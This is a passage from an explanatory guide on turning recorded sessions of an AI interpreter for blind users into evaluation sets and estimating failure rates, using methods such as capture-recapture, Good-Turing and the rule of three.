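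Reviewers also change their standards as they see more cases. Garg and colleagues initially relied on crowd workers to say whether a photo was rotated. During labelling, two of the researchers noticed that the workers' answers didn't identify rotated photos well. They went back and counted a product as rotated only if they both judged it to be more than 45 degrees from its natural position.

The same thing could happen with the curry sauce. A reviewer might label the first such case a misreading. After several more, the team might realise that the AI reads the visible words correctly but draws conclusions from half a list, and create a new category for this. If nobody relabels the earlier cases, the problem will appear to have started on the day the team created the category. Reviewers should therefore record with each label which version of the instructions they used. The team can also mix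 some old cases in with the new ones, without identifying them, to check whether its standards have changed.

### Language models as labellers

Garg and colleagues decided against using a language model to mark their captions, although a model could label thousands of cases for much less than human reviewers would charge. They cite earlier research in which models' judgments agreed well with humans' on simple questions but could be too lenient about slightly wrong descriptions, such as one that confuses Coke Zero with Diet Coke.

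A lenient model can understate the error rate even when its labels mostly match human ones. In an invented example, humans judge 20 of 100 captions to be wrong. The model marks 12 of those as wrong and the other eight as correct, and it marks the remaining 80 captions as correct. Its labels match the human ones on 92% of captions, and kappa is about 0.71, which looks respectable, but the reported error rate falls from 20% to 12%. A developer should therefore check how many wrong answers the model marks as correct, as well as its overall agreement.

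Newer models are probably better at this, though direct evidence is scarce. In the robot study, GPT-6 Astra had a similar task: judging from camera images whether the robot was making progress. Shen and colleagues found 23 scenes in which the robot stalled, then completed the same step after the model intervened. But in one scene that the robot had completed alone, the model told it to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn. A labelling model that made this mistake would record a failure where none had occurred.

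A different supervising model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also preserved almost as many of the robot's own successes, but it rescued 23 scenes instead of 37. Some of that gap may reflect how well each model corrected the problems it detected. Still, a developer that switches labelling models between product versions should relabel the old cases, or it may mistake a change in the labeller for a change in the product.

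For an AI interpreter, a labelling model is probably safest when it drafts the factual fields, such as the task and the text on the package, and people correct them. A labelling model from the same family as the system under test may misread the same date on a creased package and mark the wrong answer as right, so people should check a random sample of the cases it accepts as well as the ones it flags.

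## Turning recorded cases into an evaluation set

After labelling, the collected cases include duplicates and personal details, and a disproportionate share come from a few heavy users. A developer turns them into an evaluation set in six steps: removing duplicates, grouping the cases, writing a pass criterion for each, removing personal data, splitting the cases by user and date, and freezing a version.

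### From recordings to test cases

The woman who asked ChatGPT 18 times whether an umbrella was in view produced only one case. If the developer kept all 18 recordings, a new version that found the umbrella would get credit 18 times for one improvement. It is better to keep one recording and note how many it stands for. But the similar cases from the two users with creased milk cartons should both stay, because the second shows that the first wasn't a fluke.

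The developer then groups cases by the assumption they broke. A creased milk carton, a crumpled receipt and a soft bread wrapper belong together because all three break the assumption that print lies flat. Sorting them by object would hide this pattern. Grouping also shows where the developer needs more cases, since three are too few to compare two versions of the system reliably.

A label records the right answer, but a pass criterion also has to cover other acceptable answers and how long the system may take. For the milk carton, the AI might pass if it gives the date as 3 October, or if it says it can't read the date and asks the user to flatten the carton. It would fail if it gave any other date or took more than ten seconds.

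Timing matters even more for systems that speak unprompted. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 set-ups of AI models that watch live video, using 123 public videos and 277 synthetic ones. The synthetic videos made it possible to show falls and other hazards without endangering anyone. Each required response has a time window. In one video, the assistant has to report that a lift door has opened. One model did so 2.4 seconds after the window closed, which counted as a miss.

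Another 110 of the 400 videos require the assistant to stay silent throughout. Without these, a model that talked constantly could look good. JoyAI responded correctly and on time at 20% of the moments that called for help, more than any other model, but it spoke in all 110 videos that required silence. Gander stayed silent in 99% of those videos but responded correctly at only 1% of the moments that called for help. The best model got everything right in 13 (4.48%) of the 290 videos that called for help. Four human annotators averaged 53%, so the criteria are demanding even for people.

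Removing personal data can make a case easier or impossible to answer. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,413 short videos in which visually impaired volunteers filmed something and asked a question about it aloud. The researchers deleted videos with sensitive content and pixelated identifying details in the rest. But if a volunteer asks who sent a letter, pixelating the sender's name makes the question unanswerable.

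A developer could instead reprint the letter with an invented name, fold it in the same place and film it in the same light. The developer could then run the old version of the AI 20 times on each recording to check whether the replacement is equally hard. If the AI fails 18 times on the original but only 5 times on the replacement, the replacement has lost most of the difficulty.

### Splitting by user and date

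Recordings from one user tend to show the same kitchen, the same brands and the same unsteady hand. If a developer trains a model on some of these recordings and tests it on others, the model can do well partly because it has learned that kitchen. The developer should therefore put all of a user's cases in either the training set or the test set.

Gao and colleagues used 8,037 videos for training and 5,376 for testing, but they don't say whether they kept each volunteer's videos in the same set. This makes the scores of the models they trained harder to interpret. It doesn't affect their results for models used as released. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of these, scoring 3.45 out of 5 on questions about colour but only 2.54 on questions about distance.

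The dates of recorded cases matter because products and their users change. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for general-purpose chatbots from over 70,000 logged interactions with a Chinese AI assistant, whose users had opted in. It also trains a judge, a model that predicts whether a user would like a reply. The judge's training data came from May 2026 and the test cases from January to March. This prevents the same conversation from appearing in both sets, but a developer that wants to know how a system will perform next month should test on sessions recorded after the training data.

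The strictest test uses sessions recorded after training ended, from people who are not in the training data. Suppose a model gets 90% of later cases right for users whose earlier recordings were in its training data, but 78% for new users. Some of that gap may come from new users having harder tasks, but much of it could come from the model having trained on the other users' recordings. The 78% is the better estimate of the model's accuracy for the next person who signs up.

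Finally, the developer freezes the recordings, labels, pass criteria and scoring method under one version number. The scoring method is included because changing it can greatly change the scores. In *UXBench*, a judge based on Gemini rated 93.3% of DeepSeek-R1's replies satisfactory, but the judge that Hong and colleagues had trained rated only 39.5% satisfactory. If someone finds a wrong label, the correction should wait for the next version.

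### Three sets from one collection

A developer will want to know whether old failures have come back, which situations the system handles badly, and how often it fails in ordinary use. Each question requires a different selection of cases from the same collection.

| Set | What goes in | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | Failures that engineers have already repaired | Whether the repairs still work |
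| Challenge set | A similar number of cases for each broken assumption, including staged ones | Which situations are still hard |
| Representative sample | Sessions drawn by chance, most of them successful | How often the system fails in use, after weighting |

A good system should pass almost everything in the regression set. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide for software teams, recommends writing a test for every incident in real use and keeping it permanently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that teams who catch problems only in real use, rather than by testing before release, can get stuck in a loop where fixing one failure creates others.

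A score on a regression set is easy to misread because the set contains no sessions that the old version handled correctly. Suppose version A of an AI interpreter fails in 5% of sessions, and the developer collects 300 typical failures. Version B passes 270 of them, or 90%, so the remaining old failures make up about 0.5% of all sessions. If version B also fails in 6% of the sessions that version A handled correctly, that adds failures in 0.95 × 6% = 5.7% of all sessions. Version B would then fail in 6.2% of sessions, compared with 5% for version A.

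The scores in *UXBench* can be misread in a similar way. It has 7,400 cases, and 4,900 of them come from conversations in which a user had reacted badly to the original reply. The models that Hong and colleagues tested gave satisfactory replies to an average of 45.9% of these cases. On three public benchmarks with the same judge, the figure was between 69.1% and 84.1%. The mix of topics in *UXBench* resembles real use, but the researchers deliberately selected failures, so the 45.9% does not mean that more than half of the assistant's users are unhappy.

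Another 2,000 cases are split evenly between replies that users reacted well to and replies they reacted badly to, and the model has to tell which is which. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good replies but only 11.6% of the bad ones, so its overall accuracy was 55.6%. If only 5% of replies were bad, as might happen in a real service, the same model would be 95% accurate while missing almost nine out of ten bad replies.

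*UXBench*'s method of selecting failures would also be unsuitable for a challenge set of edge cases. One AI model proposed failures from the logs, and another scored them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how representative they were. Cases were kept only if they averaged at least 4 and scored at least 3 on every quality. This is sensible for studying common complaints, but it could easily discard a strange failure that had happened only once.

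### When a case stops being evidence

Suppose engineers watch the recording of the creased milk carton and add creased labels to the training data, and the next version reads the date correctly. This shows that the fix worked for that carton, but it is weak evidence that the model can read other creased labels. The same applies if the engineers never train on the recording but keep adjusting the instructions until the model reads that date correctly.

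The developer can get better evidence by holding back some of the similar cases. If 12 users had creased labels, engineers could study six of the recordings and leave the other six unopened. A version that passes all six studied cases but only two of the others probably generalizes poorly to new creased labels.

An evaluation set becomes less reliable when the developer uses it to choose between versions, even if nobody studies its cases closely. Suppose ten versions each have an 80% chance of passing any given case. On a set of 100 cases, their scores will differ by luck, and if the results are independent, the best score will average about 86%. A developer that picks the top version and reports the 86% overstates how good it is. The chosen version needs another test on cases that weren't used to choose it.

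Once engineers have studied a failure from the challenge set, it belongs in the regression set and shouldn't go back. When they have studied failures from the representative sample, the developer has to replace the whole sample with newly drawn sessions, preferably from users whose recordings the engineers haven't seen. If the developer moved out only the failures, the remaining sample would consist entirely of successes and the next version would look almost perfect.

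This requires a continuing supply of labelled sessions. A developer that stops supervising sessions no longer records takeovers, so it would have to rely more on random audits to find new cases.

### The replay problem

The people in recordings also cannot respond to a new version of the system. Suppose a user holds up a jar with half the label out of the frame. The old version guessed the label's text, while the new version says "move left". The recorded user doesn't move, so the rest of the label never appears. If passing requires a correct reading, the new version fails even though its response was better.

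The opposite can happen too. In the curry sauce case, the human interpreter had the user turn the jar until the word "cashews" came into view. A new version of the system that watches the entire recording will also see the word, but only because the interpreter gave the right instruction.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of AI systems that guide people through physical tasks have largely relied on such replays. There are three ways to deal with the problem.

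The easiest method is to stop the recording just before the new version's reply could change what happens, and score only that reply. *VisAssist* suits this method because its videos average ten seconds and about 17% of them come with a suggestion for how to film better, so an AI that says "move the camera left" can pass. Every version also gets the same input. But this method can't show whether the advice works. The user might move too far, or the model might give good advice once and then fail to track the camera's position.

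Stopping the recording to ask a question can also make the task much easier. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live correctly answered 78.25% of multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say in the *Omni-Life* videos. When it had to watch the same videos and decide when to speak, it responded correctly and on time at only 3.42% of the required moments. A developer that quoted the first figure for a system meant to speak unprompted would mislead its users.

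The second option is to have blind users repeat the case with the new version, trying to read the same jar in the same light. This shows whether they can follow the instructions, but it is slow. If ten users each repeated 30 cases at five minutes per case, they would need 25 hours in total for every version. They would also start to remember the jars, so the developer would have to vary the products.

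Using stand-ins for blind users is easier but less convincing. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 530 videos from visually impaired people. Because public videos of someone following step-by-step guidance were scarce, trained annotators studied the real videos and then filmed another 231. The staged videos average under a minute, compared with about five minutes for the real ones, and someone imitating a blind person may still tend to point the camera at the right object. The staged videos are also fixed recordings, so the models being tested could not affect what happened in them. Even so, they were useful because they revealed that models sometimes told the user to "pick it up" without explaining where the object was.

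The third option is to simulate the user. Zheng and colleagues built 315 scenarios in which an AI model plays someone who is cooking, doing household tasks or changing phone settings. The simulated user acts on the assistant's advice and makes mistakes at planned points. The scenario continues while the assistant prepares its response. In the household scenarios, the user walks a metre every 1.2 seconds, so advice that takes six seconds could arrive after they have walked five metres. The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 53.5% of the tasks in time.

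People's preferences agreed with the researchers' automatic measure of interaction quality 78.5% of the time, but a developer can learn little from this about blind users. The simulated users differ in skill, trust, speed and how much they mind interruptions, but not in eyesight. They also receive a structured description of their surroundings, so they can know where a pan is even if the assistant gives the wrong location. To simulate a blind user, the developer would have to remove that description and model what the person knows from touch, hearing and memory.

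Simulated users can give misleading results even in text conversations, where eyesight matters less. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real people who asked a customer service agent to handle tasks such as returning an order. It used 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but the gap was larger on some tasks. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its rate with them had been 60%.

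Part of this difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average error of 20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). In a separate test on 115 tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

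A reasonable approach is to replay every case up to the first reply that could change the user's behaviour, use simulation to search for problems in longer interactions, and reserve tests with real users for cases where success depends on guidance. A failure in simulation is worth investigating even if the simulated user is unrealistic, but a success should be confirmed with real users.

### Are real recordings enough?

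*SenWorld* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that even a large set of recordings from real users can miss important cases. Researchers at ByteDance tested an assistant that finds information on a user's smartphone. The assistant had already passed a benchmark built from real users' data.

The researchers simulated a day in the lives of 16 people in Beijing, who moved around the city, called and texted one another, and made notes, which filled each simulated phone with records. They then generated 717 questions about the phones, each with a known record as the answer, so they didn't need a human or an AI to judge whether the assistant had found the right one.

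The assistant answered 709 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. Of those eight, five concerned call history and three concerned text messages. Most of them depended on whether the user had sent or received a message, or on a relationship such as "my wife". The researchers had rated six of the eight easy, so their difficulty ratings did not help predict the failures.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the existing benchmark does not detect these defects. But this doesn't necessarily show that generated cases find problems better than real ones. The benchmark was the assistant's existing evaluation set, so engineers may already have fixed the failures it revealed. A fresh set of real questions might have revealed the same eight defects, or different ones. Comparing new cases of both kinds would have been informative.

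The simulation also has gaps. Real text messages were about twice as long as the simulated ones. Only seven of the 16 people spoke to one another, and one married couple accounted for 69% of what they said. An evaluation set containing only these cases would miss problems caused by long messages or years of accumulated contacts.

Still, the study shows that a system can pass a benchmark from real users and have simple defects. For an AI interpreter, this is another reason to add staged cases involving material that Aira's rules exclude, such as prescriptions and bank letters. Staged cases don't belong in the representative sample, because how often a case is staged doesn't reflect how often users encounter it.

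### How a set ages

An evaluation set becomes less useful as models improve, because they pass most of the old cases and their new failures are missing from the set. Published cases can also end up in training data. Hong and colleagues ask people to use the *UXBench* data only for evaluation, but they can't easily enforce this. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing only some of the cases.

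Recorded cases can also become outdated as devices change. The *VisAssist* videos are 448 pixels square and no more than 15 seconds long, so they can't be used to test how well a system would use a sharper picture or remember something it saw ten minutes earlier. A set recorded on phones contains many badly aimed photos, whereas a camera in a pair of glasses points wherever the user's head does. Glasses may fix some of these framing problems but create others. For example, when someone holds a packet at chest height to feel for the opening, it may be below the camera's view.

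Users change as well. People learn which questions an AI answers well and stop asking the others, so later recordings may show more successes even if the AI hasn't changed. Beginners who join after a public release will make mistakes that experienced testers had learned to avoid. The developer can see these changes by drawing a new representative sample every few months, but an old sample will gradually stop representing the product's users.

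The standard for a good answer can also change. *EgoBlind* is a set of videos from blind people with questions and answers. In one video, the user asks whether anyone is helping them find items on the shelves, and the original answer was "Yes." *PAVE* (2026) replaces this with an answer that also says the person is standing on the user's left, which is more useful to someone who wants to turn and speak to the helper. But a model that passed under the old answer might now fail, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

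A developer can keep its records comparable by running at least one old version of the system on both the old and new sets. Suppose version A scores 82% on the old set and 71% on the new one, and version B scores 75% on the new one. Version B is four percentage points better on the same cases, but someone who saw only the 82% and the 75% would think the system had got worse.

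## Estimating the failure rate and what has not been seen

A regression set can show whether old failures have come back. To decide whether users still need a supervisor, a developer also has to know how often the system fails in ordinary use, including failures nobody noticed. Suppose an AI interpreter for blind people handles 10,000 supervised sessions. Supervisors and users flag 400 of them, and reviewers confirm an error in 240 of those. Reviewers then watch a random sample of 600 of the 9,600 unflagged sessions and find six more errors.

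### Weighting the audit

The reviewers audited one in 16 of the unflagged sessions, so the six errors they found there represent about 96. The estimated total is 240 + 96 = 336 errors, or 3.36% of sessions. The same records can easily produce a very different figure.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 240 / 400 | 60% | How many flagged sessions contained an error |
| 246 / 1,000 | 24.6% | How many reviewed sessions contained an error |
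| 240 / 10,000 | 2.4% | How many sessions contained an error that someone flagged |
| (240 + 96) / 10,000 | 3.36% | How many sessions contained an error, flagged or not |

The 60% depends on how accurately supervisors flag sessions. If cautious supervisors flagged another 400 sessions that turned out to be fine, it would fall to 30% with no change in the AI. Quoting the 2.4% as the failure rate treats every unflagged session as a success. That misses only 29% of the errors here, but it can miss far more in other settings. According to *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, observers found 0.95 medication errors per patient per day, while voluntary reports recorded as few as 0.02.

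Epidemiologists use the same calculation to count cases of a disease. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a retirement community that offers voluntary testing. People with symptoms are more likely to volunteer, so the share of volunteers who test positive is a poor guide to the infection rate in the whole community. But if staff also test a small random sample of the other residents, they can combine the results from the two groups as above.

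Combining flags with a random sample gives a more precise estimate than a random sample alone. If the reviewers had drawn all 1,000 sessions they watched at random, they would have found about 34 errors, and the estimate of 336 would have had a margin of about 106 either way. With the flags, the margin is about 74, and the developer also has 246 recorded errors to learn from.

That margin comes from the six errors in the audit, since the other 240 were counted directly. The standard error is √(*k*(1 − *f*)) / *f*, where *k* is the number of errors the audit found and *f* is the fraction of unflagged sessions it covered. With *k* = 6 and *f* = 1/16, this is about 38, and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% interval of 262 to 410. Lyles and colleagues warn that such simple intervals often perform poorly in small samples. A method designed for small counts gives roughly 275 to 450, or 2.8% to 4.5%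 of sessions. Auditing 2,400 sessions would reduce the simple margin from 74 to about 33, but at ten minutes per session it would take 400 hours instead of 100.

The developer can audit some kinds of session at a higher rate than others. Reviewers could watch one in four sessions about medicine labels and one in 40 of the rest, as long as they count each error in a label session four times and every other error 40 times. They should draw the sample only after the deadline for flags has passed. Otherwise, supervisors who know which sessions will be audited might watch those more carefully.

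Weighting can't correct for bad labels. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to count cancer recurrences and assumes that every diagnosis is correct. If the reviewers of the AI interpreter missed a quarter of the errors in the sessions they watched, there were really eight errors in those sessions rather than the six they found, and the total would be 368. False alarms matter just as much because real errors are rare in unflagged sessions. If reviewers wrongly marked one good session in 200 as an error, about three of the six would be false alarms, and the true total would be nearer 288. Weighting also can't make up for sessions that users withheld, such as those involving bank letters.

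A user might notice an error in time to prevent a failure. The developer can estimate the residual failure rate, meaning the share of sessions that would still end in failure without a supervisor, by applying the same weights to the counterfactual labels. Suppose the reviewers think 150 of the 240 flagged errors would have led to a failure, and that four of the six unflagged ones did. The estimate is 150 + 4 × 16 = 214 sessions, or 2.1%. Nobody stepped in during those four sessions, so the reviewers are judging what actually happened, though the recording may have ended before the failure occurred.

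### Capture-recapture

The developer can also estimate the number of missed errors without an audit. Of the 240 flagged errors, supervisors found 200 and users reported 90, so 50 were on both lists. Users had reported 50 of the supervisors' 200, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all errors, the total is four times 90:

total = supervisors' errors × users' errors / errors found by both = 200 × 90 / 50 = 360

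This is capture-recapture, the method used for the earlier estimates from two hospital teams' lists of risks. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked.

Small overlaps tend to make the estimate too high, so researchers often use a corrected formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman. *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies it to two lists of patients and sets out a 95% interval. For the AI interpreter, the formula gives an estimated total of 358, with a 95% interval of 302 to 413.

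The interval accounts only for chance variation. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that users are equally likely to report an error whether or not the supervisor noticed it. But some errors are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose the developer splits the 240 errors by how plausible the wrong answer sounded.

| | Supervisors | Users | Both | Estimated total |
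|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| Plausible errors | 100 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Sum | 200 | 90 | 50 | 450 |

The sums match the original figures, but the estimate rises from 360 to 450. When both groups tend to find the same errors, their overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, a study of disease reporting, makes the same point about severe cases, which are more likely to be reported. The low total also makes reporting look more complete than it is. The AI's supervisors seem to have caught 56% of errors if there were 360, but only 44% if there were 450.

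The formula can instead overestimate the number of errors if users don't bother to report problems that the supervisor has already fixed. Suppose there are 300 errors and users would normally report 40% of them. Supervisors catch 200 and miss 100. Users report 40 of the missed errors. They would normally report 80 of the caught errors too, but they report only 50 because they consider the others settled. The lists again contain 200 and 90 errors, with 50 on both, so the formula gives 360, which is 60 too many.

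The two lists alone can't show which of these is happening. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work on why independence can't be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking the dependence between two sources requires a third.

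A random audit is a particularly good third source because chance decides which sessions it includes. If there were 450 errors, supervisors and users missed 210, and an audit of one unflagged session in 16 should find about 13. It found six, and a count that low would occur only about 2% of the time. A total of 360 fits much better, since the audit would then be expected to find between seven and eight. But the reviewers may also miss errors that look plausible, in which case the two methods' estimates could agree and both be too low.

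The estimate also depends on matching the lists correctly. A user might complain by email two days later without saying which call they mean. If the developer failed to match five of the 50 shared errors, the estimate would rise to 200 × 90 / 45 = 400. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* warns of the same inflation when researchers fail to recognise a child from the first count.

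Capture-recapture can't estimate the number of errors that neither group could have found. For example, if the AI fails to mention a wet floor just outside the camera's view, the user doesn't know the floor is wet and the supervisor can't see it.

### New kinds of error

The total number of errors doesn't show whether the next errors will resemble those already in the evaluation set. Suppose reviewers sort the 240 flagged errors by the assumption each one broke, and 18 categories contain only one error. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next flagged error belongs to a new category is 18/240, or 7.5%.

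To see why, suppose the developer sets aside one of the 240 errors at random. Its category will be missing from the other 239 only if it is one of the 18 single cases, which has a probability of 18/240. The next error should have nearly the same probability of belonging to a new category. If another 10,000 sessions produce another 240 flagged errors, the developer should expect about 18 of them to fall outside its current categories.

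The method is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their attempts to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It improved on earlier methods by using rare cases to estimate unseen ones, which is more sensible than assuming that unseen events never happen.

With 240 errors, the estimate is still rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for *n* observations. Here that means a typical error of up to five percentage points, so the real figure might be 3% or 12%. More data would help, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method is reliable for every distribution of rare events, so the developer has to assume something about how the rare categories are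 distributed.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers define the categories. If creased cartons, crumpled receipts and soft bread wrappers each have their own category, many categories will contain a single case. Merging similar categories might reduce the 18 single cases to six and lower the estimate to 2.5%, with no change in the AI. Reviewers should settle the categories before anyone counts. They should also count users as well as errors, because a category with five errors from one person's unusual oven has in effect come up only once.

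A larger problem is that the 7.5% applies only to errors that somebody flags. Suppose two of the six errors from the audit belong to categories missing from the 240. They would represent about 32 of the estimated 96 missed errors, or a third. An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain, but it would be a reason to suspect that unflagged errors are more likely than flagged ones to fall into new categories.

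Good-Turing gives no information about what the new kinds of error will be or how serious they are, and it does not give the probability of any particular one.

### No grave errors in 10,000 sessions

Suppose none of the 10,000 sessions contained a grave error, meaning one that could kill or permanently injure someone. The developer can still work out how high the risk might be. If the chance of a grave error is *p* in each session, the chance of getting through *n* independent sessions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

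(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. For 10,000 sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. A service with this clean test record and a million sessions a month could still have up to 300 grave errors a month.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons against trusting small series of keyhole operations. None of the series they examined had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

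The AI interpreter's limit of 3 grave errors in 10,000 sessions holds only if someone would have noticed a grave error in any of those sessions. Reviewers watched only 600 of the 9,600 unflagged sessions. If supervisors and users can't be relied on to flag grave errors, the limit for the unflagged sessions is 3/600, or 0.5%, which allows for up to 48 grave errors in the 9,600. If tests with planted errors showed that supervisors catch 80% of grave errors, the limit would be 3.75 in 10,000. A record with no grave errors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare unless the developer has measured how often supervisors notice them.

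To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 sessions without a grave error. A single grave error in 10,000 sessions would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need a very large number of miles to show that serious failures are rare.

Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic for making decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism builds up when people combine several limits. If the developer applies the rule separately to 20 kinds of grave error, the limits add up to 60 in 10,000, although the same clean record limits all 20 together to 3 in 10,000. The rule can also mislead people comparing systems, because a system with 1,000 clean sessions has a limit ten times as high as one with 10,000 but may be just as safe.

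Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using whatever else is known about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose tests with staged medicine labels led the developer to expect one grave error in 5,000 sessions, and it gives that expectation as much weight as 5,000 real sessions. After 10,000 sessions without a grave error, its estimate would be 1 in 15,000, with an upper limit of 2 in 10,000. This method makes better use of the evidence, but the estimate depends on the starting expectation, and a developer that wants to remove supervisors has a reason to choose a favourable one. When the decision is whether to remove them, it seems best to report the rule-of-three limit as well.

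### Many sessions from the same users

The rule of three also assumes the sessions are independent, but one person's sessions tend to be alike. Suppose 500 people had 20 sessions each. In the extreme case, whether a grave error happens depends entirely on the user, for example on whether they own a pill bottle that the AI always misreads. Each user's other 19 sessions then add no information to the first. The developer has effectively tested 500 users, and the upper limit is 3 in 500, or 0.6% of users.

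Most risks are somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of sessions is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 sessions are worth about 3,450, and the limit rises from 3 to about 9 in 10,000. The developer can't measure ρ for grave errors if it hasn't seen any. It could estimate ρ from milder errors, though these may cluster differently. If a few people account for many of the sessions, as in the camera study, the effective number is lower still.

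Different users' sessions can also be related. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that all the vehicles in a fleet have the same software defects, and that events such as a blizzard or Halloween affect many vehicles at once. If a pharmacy chain redesigned its labels, hundreds of blind customers could get the same wrong answer within a week. The 10,000 sessions from before the redesign would provide almost no information about this risk, however many people had taken part.

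Software updates cause a similar problem. In a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman notes that every update may invalidate previous experience. If the developer replaced the model halfway through the 10,000 sessions, only 5,000 of them tested the current version. Counting only those 5,000 doubles the limit to 6 in 10,000. This may be too strict for a small change to the voice, but it is reasonable for a new model.

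### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman argues that repairing each failure as it appears may do very little to make a system safe if most failures come from a huge number of rare causes, which together form a "heavy tail". In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two self-driving cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average.

The first car has 100 possible surprises, each turning up once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developers have seen each one about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each turning up once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

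The same arithmetic applies to the AI interpreter. Suppose ten of the 10,000 sessions contained an error that was serious but not grave, a rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the developer perfectly repairs every category of error it has seen.

| | 10 equally likely categories | 100,000 equally likely categories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each category per session | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected serious errors in 10,000 sessions | 10 | 10 |
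| Expected share of categories seen | 63% | 0.01% |
| Expected error rate after repairs | 0.037% | 0.09999% |

The 63% is the chance that a category turns up at least once, 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000. With 100,000 categories, the ten errors almost certainly come from ten different categories, and fixing those leaves the other 99,990. The developer would need 100 million sessions to see 63% of the 100,000.

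Both versions of the AI have the same error rate before the repairs, so a developer couldn't tell them apart from the rate alone, but Good-Turing can help. With ten categories, about 37% of the serious errors should be the only one of their kind, which matches the share of the original error rate that survives the repairs. With 100,000 categories, almost all should be. Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, but if all ten were different, the developer should not expect repairing them individually to lower the error rate much.

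It should make this calculation separately for serious errors. The 7.5% for all 240 flagged errors suggests that repairing every known category would remove most errors of the kind people flag, but this may not hold for the serious ones. Common mistakes, such as misjudging glare, could account for most of the 240 while the serious errors are nearly all different from one another.

Real systems probably have both common and rare causes of failure, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose half of the 0.1% failure rate comes from ten categories and half from 100,000 others. After 100,000 sessions, the developer has fixed almost all of the common half, and the rate has fallen to about 0.05%. Another 100,000 sessions hardly change it, though anyone extrapolating from the first improvement would have expected it to keep falling.

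Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to ISO 21448, the standard that sorts situations into known and unknown. They say that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards to be highly confident of safety might cost more than any company could afford, even if all the evidence from known hazards suggests that the system is safe enough.

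The argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which is hard to measure. In the 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In his recent writing, he is more confident that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and the experience of robotaxi companies somewhat supports this. But a service that reads labels indoors may have a lighter tail than a car in traffic.

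Fixing one category of failure can also reduce failures in others. If the developer teaches the AI to read creased cartons, it may also get better at crumpled receipts that no tester has shown it. A new model may improve on thousands of unrecorded cases at once. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues instead that the world varies in so many ways that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially, and that fixing one won't fix the others. That seems too strong for AI models, which generalise to some extent, but the developer can test it by holding back similar cases as described earlier.

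However, a repair may fail even on the case it was meant for. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that when a system is trained end to end, from camera images to driving decisions, it is harder to find the training data that will change a bad behaviour.

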